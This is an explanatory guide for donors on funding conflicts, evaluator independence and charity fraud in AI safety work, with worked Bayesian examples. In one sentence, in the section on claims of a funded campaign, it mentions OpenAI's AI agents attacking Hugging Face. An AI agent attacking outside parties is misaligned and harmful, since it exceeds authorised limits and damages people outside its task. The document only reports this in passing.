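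- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement publicly. It asked before the launch in November, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.
- Epoch could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It told some of them, but not all, and didn't name the company.

OpenAI had paid for the test and largely owned it. This arrangement gave it an advantage over its rivals, because it could run the test as often as it liked. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could keep that promise and still improve its models by using the test to choose between experimental versions. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the 25.2% that OpenAI reported for o3 was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until Epoch had run its own test.

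Several commenters said they objected to the secrecy but not to the sponsorship. Some mathematicians might have refused to help if they had known that OpenAI would get their work. A donor reading about FrontierMath in November 2024 could not have known that Epoch was being paid by a company it was measuring.

Epoch promised to tell contributors and the public from the start about industry sponsors and access to data. It now lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though without amounts. It also says it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. These disclosures are better than many organisations', but the problem in 2024 became widely known only after one of Epoch's contractors complained in public.

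### Rules on payment and access

METR has stricter rules on payment than Epoch. Besides refusing money from AI companies, it cannot accept donations made by employees of the leading ones or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*. But it accepts large amounts of free model use, as it did for the Hugging Face inquiry. Its website lists supporters including The Audacious Project, Pew, Schmidt Sciences and people at the trading firm Jane Street, but not the amounts they gave, so a donor can't tell how much METR depends on any one of them.

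Other evaluators have made different choices. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar dangers, thinks AI evaluators should be paid the way evaluators in established industries are. The table compares four policies, including Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* and Apollo Research's published norms.

| Evaluator | Money from AI companies | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
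| METR | Refuses payment but accepts free model use | Also refuses gifts from the companies' staff |
| Transluce | May accept payment, but received none in 2025 | Publishes the share of revenue from AI companies and their staff |
| Apollo Research | Generally asks for the market rate | Refuses fees that depend on the result |
| Epoch AI | Accepts contracts | Lists clients and seeks full editorial independence |

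Donations from AI companies' employees can create a conflict of interest. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as unrestricted donations. METR would have refused all of these donations. Transluce at least publishes the percentages so that readers can see the conflict, and it bars people with a significant financial interest in a company from evaluating that company's systems.

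An evaluator that refuses an AI company's money still needs the company to grant it access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has there. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre with some of them. Gyges says METR would probably have to step aside if the rules for financial auditors applied to it.

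A month later, Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its systems comparable to what its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. But Anthropic has three levels of outside access, and groups at the lowest, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

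Publication rights matter because a company can hide evidence without changing a conclusion. In a separate project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say so and to describe what was missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may well be true, but Anthropic was deciding what to redact from an assessment of itself.

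Staff members' next jobs can also create a conflict. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) cites METR's own disclosures that one evaluator on that assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic. Yet METR could correctly answer "No" when a checklist for evaluators asked whether anyone on the project also worked for Anthropic at the time. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

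Bak-Coleman also warns about ties to competitors. OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. The evaluators' standard would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds, but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI on that basis alone.

### Income that grows with alarm

A group that refuses all company money may still have a reason to make AI sound more dangerous than it is. If a frightening news story doubles a campaign's donations, the campaign can hire more people, and its staff will remember which message worked. Even if nobody lies, groups with frightening messages may grow faster than groups with careful ones.

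On their fundraising page, AIGSI × AISGF, two groups that campaign on extinction risk, describe a chatbot that argues that AI might kill everyone, and they offer the number of people persuaded as evidence that their approach works. On average, users reported moving nearly halfway towards having "Completely changed my mind". This is a reasonable measure of a persuasion campaign, but it would look just as good if the message were exaggerated. A donor who wants accurate warnings also needs to know whether the groups correct their mistakes and whether they ever publish reassuring evidence.

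A research group can have the same incentive if most of its donors are already worried. METR's donors would probably lose interest if it repeatedly found that AI posed no catastrophic risk, while the companies could cut off its access if its findings were too damaging. These pressures push in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

### The charge of a funded campaign

In November 2025, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said that public distrust of AI had been manufactured, according to Fortune (2025). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a small group of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the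 crypto exchange FTX.

Her estimates of the total have grown. In her Techdirt article *2023*, about that year's "AI panic", she put funding from the effective altruism movement at half a billion dollars since 2014. By November 2025, her figure was more than $1 billion. Her October 2026 map reportedly reaches $2.879 billion, but this total combines past grants with transfers between organisations, recommendations and projections.

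Adding together transfers, recommendations and projections can count the same money more than once, or count money that nobody has spent. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a fund, which recommends all of it to a laboratory, and the laboratory expects to raise another $10 million next year. The total would be $30 million, although the laboratory has received at most $10 million.

Another critic, the campaign group Bull Moose Project, gave an even larger total, claiming that a network centred on Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, according to the *New York Post* report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Coefficient's own figures for AI safety come to about $1.5 billion for 2024 to 2026, including what it still expected to commit this year. The larger total presumably includes other donors, other causes or both.

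Still, Weiss-Blatt's main point doesn't depend on the exact total. The funders' own figures show that a few donors pay for much of the research, training and campaigning about catastrophic AI risk. If five of these groups give the same warning, the same person may be funding all five.

The grants are largely public, as defenders point out, and Weiss-Blatt built her 2023 total from funders' websites and public databases. But the information doesn't always reach the people who need it. A legislator may not know that the same foundation funds both the witness at a hearing and the think tank whose report the witness cites.

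They also point out that the AI industry spent far more on federal lobbying in 2025 than AI safety groups did. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes much AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. But *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that by October 2026 the committee had reported no new donations for a quarter, and that committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of election money. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action make it hard to treat "industry" and "safety" as opposing sides.

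Some people have also given up good jobs to warn the public. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Robert O'Callahan left a Google team that was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Zvi argues that AI companies wouldn't discourage staff from discussing extinction if such talk were a marketing strategy. Resigning is evidence that someone is sincere, because a person who didn't believe the warning would have little reason to give up the job. It is much weaker evidence that the warning is correct, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

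A list of grants isn't enough to justify Sacks's word "manufactured". Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction make people somewhat more worried, so paid publicity could have an effect. But in a poll that Zvi cites, 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses. Donors worried about extinction didn't cause OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and they are unlikely to have created all of the concern about jobs.

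Other critics make almost the opposite accusation. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that warnings about extinction helped AI companies divert politicians from more immediate harms and stricter rules. It is easy to think of a motive for either side, so a motive alone can't show who is right.

### When funding should lower trust

A claim isn't false just because someone had an incentive to make it. MIRI paid for Kaas's defence of existential risk charities, but anyone can check the arithmetic, so the payment hardly matters. Who funds a claim matters much more when outsiders can't see the evidence and have to rely on the organisation's judgement.

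A conflict also lowers trust more when the organisation says what its funders want to hear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. An evaluator with no stake in the answer warns about 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Another evaluator earns more when people are alarmed, and warns about 98% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. Both give an all-clear to the models they don't warn about.

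| Evaluator | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| No stake in the answer | 43% | 3.4% |
| Earns more from alarm | 23% | 2.4% |

The second evaluator's warning is weak evidence, because it would probably have given one anyway. Its all-clear is slightly stronger evidence than the first evaluator's, because giving it costs the second evaluator money. If an evaluator wants to please a company, its warnings are stronger evidence than its all-clears, for the same reasons.

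In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But it also said, contrary to Anthropic's view, that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review less than two weeks before Anthropic sold its shares to the public. The disagreement is evidence that METR will contradict a company it depends on for access, although it doesn't show how METR would act if the company threatened to end that access.

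### Questions to ask an organisation

- **What share of your income comes from your largest donor?** It also helps to ask how long the organisation could survive without that donor, and whether its other funders get their money from the same person.
- **What have AI companies or their employees given you?** The answer should cover fees, donations, free model use and contracts with competitors, with amounts. If a contract keeps a sponsor's name secret, the organisation should at least say that it has such a contract.
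- **Who can change or block what you publish?** A company may have good reasons to remove customer data or security details. The organisation should be free to say that it removed something and whether the missing evidence affected the conclusions.
- **What do your staff and board members own, and where might they work next?** This includes shares in AI companies, shares held by a spouse, recent jobs and current job talks. A good answer names the people who stepped aside from particular projects because of a conflict.

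## Telling fraud from honest failure

An organisation can lie in answer to all of these questions. Donors may use the word "scam" for several different things, including a group that misled them and one whose work came to nothing. In the invented case of Millrace, the staff did real work but hid a weakness in their test from donors for months. That was dishonest, but a donor who treated them as thieves would have missed the chance to get the test fixed.

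### Five different complaints

| Complaint | What happens | What public records can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A fake charity | Someone collects money for work that nobody intends to do | Sometimes a missing registration or missing tax returns, although a fraudster can register too |
| Theft from a real charity | An insider or contractor takes money meant for the work | In the US, losses above a threshold, if the charity discovers and reports them |
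| False claims about results | Staff do some work but knowingly tell donors untrue things about it | Very little, because tax returns cover money and not whether the work succeeded |
| A changed mission | The organisation turns to a purpose its donors did not choose | Changes to its legal documents, but not a gradual change in priorities |
| Sincere work that fails | Staff do what they promised, and it doesn't achieve its aim | Almost nothing, unless the staff publish the failure |

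Fake charities, theft and false claims all involve deceit, but people can change a charity's mission because they honestly decide that their old plan was wrong. MIRI publicly announced both the failure of its main research programme and its change of mission. A charity that someone has stolen from may still be doing good work, and the thief has wronged its staff as well as its donors.

False claims are the hardest to tell from honest error, because the difference depends on what the staff knew. Suppose a training programme tells donors in March that 60% of its graduates work in AI safety, when the true figure is 35%. The staff were careless if they counted everyone who had attended a conference on the subject, but they lied if they had surveyed the graduates in January and knew the true figure. No public record would show which happened, but a donor can ask to see the survey, its date and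 the number of people who replied.

No wholly fake AI safety charity has become widely known. That is only weak evidence that none exists, because a small fake charity could collect donations for a few months and disappear before anyone wrote about it.

### How often charities lose money to fraud

Nobody knows what share of charities are fraudulent. According to Fortune (2026), there is no clear data on how common nonprofit fraud is or how it compares with fraud in companies and government agencies. The best figures cover only detected cases, and they mostly concern theft from real organisations.

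The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) is a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyses 2,402 cases from around the world in which people enriched themselves by misusing their employer's money or property. ACFE members investigated these cases between January 2024 and September 2025. Nonprofits were the victims in 10% of them. Their median loss was $69,000, the lowest of any type of organisation, compared with $104,000 across all cases.

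The 10% is nonprofits' share of the cases investigators submitted, so it depends on how many nonprofits there are and how often they call in an investigator. It does not mean that one charity in ten suffers a fraud. The same investigators estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, but that is their opinion about organisations in general, not a measurement of charities.

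The cases are more useful for showing how thefts happen. Among 82 cases at religious, charitable and social service organisations, 37% involved corruption such as bribes or conflicts of interest, 27% involved improper bills and 24% improper expense claims. Some involved more than one.

An audit gives less protection against theft than donors might expect. External auditors checked the accounts at 83% of the victim organisations in the whole study, but they were the first to discover only a few per cent of the frauds. Tips led to 43% of the discoveries, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Nonprofits that trained their employees to recognise fraud typically uncovered it after 8 months, compared with 18 months for those that didn't. Better-run nonprofits may be more likely to offer training, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

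Many organisations also keep frauds quiet. They referred only 54% of the cases to the police, and 35% of the organisations that did not refer a case gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

#### What US nonprofits have to report

In October 2013, the *Washington Post* reported that more than 1,000 US nonprofits had disclosed a significant loss to theft, fraud or other unauthorised use between 2008 and 2012. The law firm Venable's guide, *Preventing Fraud and Embezzlement in Your Nonprofit Organization* (2013), puts the total at hundreds of millions of dollars. The losses included $43 million at an AIDS organisation, $60 million at a charity for Holocaust survivors and $106 million at a university, according to IRE (2013), an association of investigative reporters.

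The reporters looked for nonprofits that had ticked a box on Form 990. The question dates only from 2008, and smaller nonprofits and private foundations did not have to answer it, according to the trade magazine Nonprofit Quarterly. The count therefore leaves out many organisations, and readers can't calculate a rate from it unless they know how many had to answer. Nonprofit Quarterly also objected that the headline made the charities sound complicit, when employees, suppliers and financial advisers appeared to have cheated them.

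In its instructions for Form 990, the IRS, the US tax agency, calls the misuse of a nonprofit's assets a "diversion". A nonprofit must report its diversions if the total it discovers in a year exceeds the smallest of these amounts:

- 5% of its gross receipts for the year
- 5% of its total assets at the end of the year
- $250,000

For example, a group with receipts of $1 million and assets of $400,000 must report losses above $20,000. A group with $30 million of each only has to report losses above $250,000, so its answer could omit a $200,000 theft by an employee. A loss of $69,000, ACFE's median for nonprofits, would exceed the threshold only if the organisation's receipts or assets were below $1.38 million.

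Losses count in the year the nonprofit discovers them, even if it later gets the money back. The nonprofit has to explain what happened, how much it lost and what it did about it, but should not name the culprit. A "No" therefore means only that the nonprofit has not reported discovering a large loss. A "Yes" may come from an organisation with poor controls or from one that looked carefully and told the truth, as the Singularity Institute did after its 2009 theft.

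### When the donor is the fraud

A well-meaning charity can also get into trouble because one of its donors is a fraud. In 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that supported work on AI safety among other causes. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November that year, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

When a donor goes bankrupt, a charity loses whatever the donor had promised but not yet paid. It may also have to return gifts it has already received, because the donor's creditors can try to recover them. Suppose a donor promises a research group $600,000 but goes bankrupt after paying $400,000, of which the group has spent $250,000. The group won't receive the other $200,000. If it has to return everything it received, it must hand over the $150,000 it has left and find another $250,000. Later donations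 to the group may in effect go to the failed donor's creditors.

One recipient of FTX money was Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity in the effective altruism movement. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) sets out what the regulator for England and Wales learned about it:

1. When FTX failed, the charity held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and organisations connected with it.
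2. Two of its trustees also had roles in FTX's philanthropy. One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and the other was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund.
3. The charity reported the problem to the regulator on 19 November 2022. By 2 December, it had excluded both trustees from decisions about the bankruptcy.
4. The other trustees set the FTX money aside and asked the National Crime Agency for the legal protection they needed before dealing with funds that might be criminal.
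5. After taking independent legal advice, the charity agreed to return $4,246,503. The regulator had no part in that settlement.

Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* puts the donations much higher, at $26.8 million. That figure may cover more than the UK charity, or a longer period.

Effective Ventures (2024) said it was pleased that the inquiry had found "no wrongdoing". The regulator praised the trustees for acting "diligently and quickly", and found no evidence that any of them had acted against the charity's interests. But it also found that the two trustees' dual roles made it unclear at times whether they were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation. New trustees had not had to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed. The charity had not followed its financial policies properly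 or reviewed them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

A careful donor could have discovered some of these weaknesses earlier by asking where the trustees worked, whether they had to declare their interests and who checked the accounts. The answers would not have revealed the fraud, which was at FTX, but they would have shown that the charity was badly prepared if something went wrong with its largest donor. It would have been more useful to ask the charity what it would do if that donor's money stopped or had to be returned.

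### OpenAI's change from charity to company

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a changed mission. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, after OpenAI had built a for-profit business, alleging that its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity". He told the court, "I gave them free funding to create a startup" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

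Musk wanted the court to order the payment of more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the restructuring. News reports give different figures, up to $150 billion.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that its mission had not changed, that a nonprofit board still ran it, and that Musk had not required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit as a condition of his gifts. They said it had restructured because it needed to compete with Google DeepMind. They also said Musk had pushed for a for-profit arm himself and left when he failed to gain control of it. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that early in 2018 he proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla. By the time he sued, he also owned a competitor, xAI.

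On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine unanimously decided that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed three years for the claim that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, and two for the claim that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk argued that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, but the jury found that he had known enough as early as 2021. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding.

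The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, because the verdict form required them to stop once they found that a claim was late. Musk therefore has some basis for calling the result a "calendar technicality", as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), but no court has found that anyone stole a charity.

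Despite that headline, Musk had only announced an appeal. He asked the court for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case into August 2026, says the court had not yet entered that judgment and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Other parts of the case were continuing, including his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, which the judge has said she doubts. In July she appointed a mediator to help the parties settle the whole dispute.

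A donor could have learned only part of this story from public records. US nonprofits have to report significant changes to their legal documents, including changes of mission, on Form 990. But they do not have to report a diversion of assets when they transfer assets, with proper authority, to a for-profit subsidiary in exchange for a stake of equal value, because the IRS explicitly excludes such transfers. A small research charity can therefore become the owner of a large business and truthfully report that nobody diverted its assets.

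A donor who would regret paying for a company needs to deal with that before giving. They can put a condition in writing, for example that the money be spent only on safety research or that the recipient publish the results. They can also pay in yearly instalments and check the organisation's legal documents before each one. Musk's case suggests that a donor who notices a change should get legal advice soon, because a court may never hear a good claim that is filed too late.

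### How much a signal should change a donor's mind

A donor who hasn't found anything wrong still has to decide how much the reassuring signs are worth. Bayes' rule gives the answer if the donor can estimate how often genuine and fraudulent appeals show each sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of appeals are fraudulent, and that 80% of genuine appeals but only 40% of fraudulent ones show audited accounts. Out of 10,000 appeals:

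1. 200 are fraudulent, and 80 of those show audited accounts.
2. 9,800 are genuine, and 7,840 of those show audited accounts.
3. Of the 7,920 appeals with audited accounts, 80 are fraudulent, or about 1%.
4. Of the 2,080 appeals without them, 120 are fraudulent, or about 5.8%.

If the chance that an organisation is fraudulent starts at 2%, finding audited accounts halves it, and finding none nearly triples it. A polished website leaves it at 2% if fraudulent and honest organisations are equally likely to have one.

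The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 2% chance of fraud means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The donor updates the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how often fraudulent appeals show the sign divided by how often genuine ones do. For audited accounts the ratio is 40 ÷ 80, or a half, so the odds become 1 to 98. For missing accounts the ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 49.

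The answer also depends on how likely fraud was before the donor looked at the evidence, which nobody has measured. A donor might reasonably start with a low estimate for a group they met through a colleague and a much higher one for a stranger who messaged them unexpectedly.

| Chance of fraud before checking | After seeing audited accounts | If there are none |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 5.8% |
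| 10% | 5.3% | 25% |
| 30% | 18% | 56% |

A donor in the bottom row who sees audited accounts should still be more worried than a donor in the top row who sees none.

Some signs are much stronger evidence against fraud than audited accounts, such as a grant that the grantmaker confirms when the donor asks. Suppose 50% of genuine appeals but only 2% of fraudulent ones come from groups with such a grant. The likelihood ratio is then 0.04. A group with a confirmed grant but no audited accounts would have about a 0.24% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 1% for a group with audited accounts and nothing else known about it. A donor can confirm a grant with a phone call or an email.

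Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the signs are independent. They often aren't, because someone who forges an auditor's report can also forge a letter from a funder. ACFE found that perpetrators had created false physical documents in 39% of its cases. The donor should therefore contact the auditor or grantmaker using details from the auditor's or grantmaker's own website, not from the appeal.

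### Signals that are easy and hard to fake

The table lists common signals roughly from hardest to easiest to fake. This order is a judgement, and it assumes that the donor checks the signals directly.

| Signal | What a fraudster would have to do | Honest groups that may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| A grant that the grantmaker confirms | Deceive professional funders as well | New groups, and those that large funders can't support |
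| Named staff with checkable work | Recruit capable people and keep the truth from them, or corrupt them | Groups whose founders are new to the field |
| Several years of consistent tax returns | Wait for years and file false figures every time | Groups less than two years old |
| Willingness to wait and answer questions | Risk exposure while the donor checks | Groups with a real deadline or sensitive research |
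| An independent board | Find friends who will lend their names | Groups that their founders still run alone |
| Registration | Fill in forms and pay a small fee | Projects that receive gifts through another charity |
| Famous names | Add them to a website | Most small groups |

Even a confirmed grant shows only that another funder was satisfied, and FTX's philanthropy would have counted as a reputable funder in early 2022. A grant is also better evidence that an organisation is honest than that it gets results. For example, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI millions of dollars while doubting that MIRI's research was any good.

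A donor should check whether board members described as "independent" can challenge the director. The IRS doesn't count board members as independent if, for instance, the organisation pays them as staff, pays them more than $10,000 as contractors, or has certain business dealings with their family. But a large donor or a close friend of the founder can count as independent. A donor can ask a board member when the board last rejected a proposal from the director, and whether it has the power to dismiss the director.

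A famous person's endorsement is most useful to a donor when that person will say what they checked. Someone may have agreed to be listed as an adviser years ago and never attended a meeting. A fraudster can also use a real researcher's name without asking, so a donor can learn more by emailing the researcher than by reading a list of names on a website.

### Honest groups that look suspicious

New organisations often lack several of these signals at once. A US nonprofit that started in January 2026 and uses the calendar year doesn't have to file its first annual return until May 2027. If its yearly receipts are normally $50,000 or less, the IRS requires only a short electronic notice with little more than its name, address and one officer. A somewhat larger group, with receipts below $200,000 and assets below $500,000, can file a shorter form than the full return, according to the IRS's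 *Short Form Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. An established group has less excuse for missing returns, because a nonprofit that fails to file for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption.

Urgency and secrecy are also ambiguous signs of fraud in this field, because a fraudster can give the same reasons for them as an honest group. Vael Gates asked donors to fund grassroots groups within weeks, and anyone who expects dangerous AI by 2027 has a sincere reason to hurry. Some secrecy is legitimate too. A group that tests whether AI models can help someone make a biological weapon should not publish its results in full, and a campaign may not want opponents to know which legislator it is about to approach.

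When a group says its work is urgent or secret, a donor can propose a check that takes little time and reveals nothing dangerous. For example, a biosecurity group can keep its test questions private and still name an outside expert who has read them. A group with a deadline on Friday can usually arrange a call with a former employer by Wednesday. If the staff refuse every such request, or keep changing their reason for refusing, that is a much worse sign than the original urgency or secrecy.

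Suppose an invented group, Fernhill, has two staff and is seven months old. It asks a donor for $40,000 within three weeks to test a dangerous ability in a new AI model. It has no tax return, no audit and a board made up of its founders and a friend. The donor could make these checks in an afternoon:

1. She emails one founder at the university address on his published papers, to make sure that he really works for Fernhill.
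2. She asks the AI company or research group that will provide the model whether the project exists.
3. She asks the founder's last employer whether they would hire him again.
4. She asks whether an established charity can receive the money for Fernhill and pay its bills, so that the founders don't control the bank account alone.
5. She offers $10,000 now and the rest when the first tests are complete.

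An honest group can easily agree to all of this, while a fraudster would probably fail the first or second check. The remaining risk of fraud may matter less than it seems. If a gift to a fraud achieves nothing, a 5.8% chance of fraud instead of 2% lowers the gift's expected value by only about 4%. The chance that Fernhill's tests are badly designed, or that nobody acts on the results, could easily halve it. The donor should spend the rest of her time on those questions, since the five checks can't settle them.
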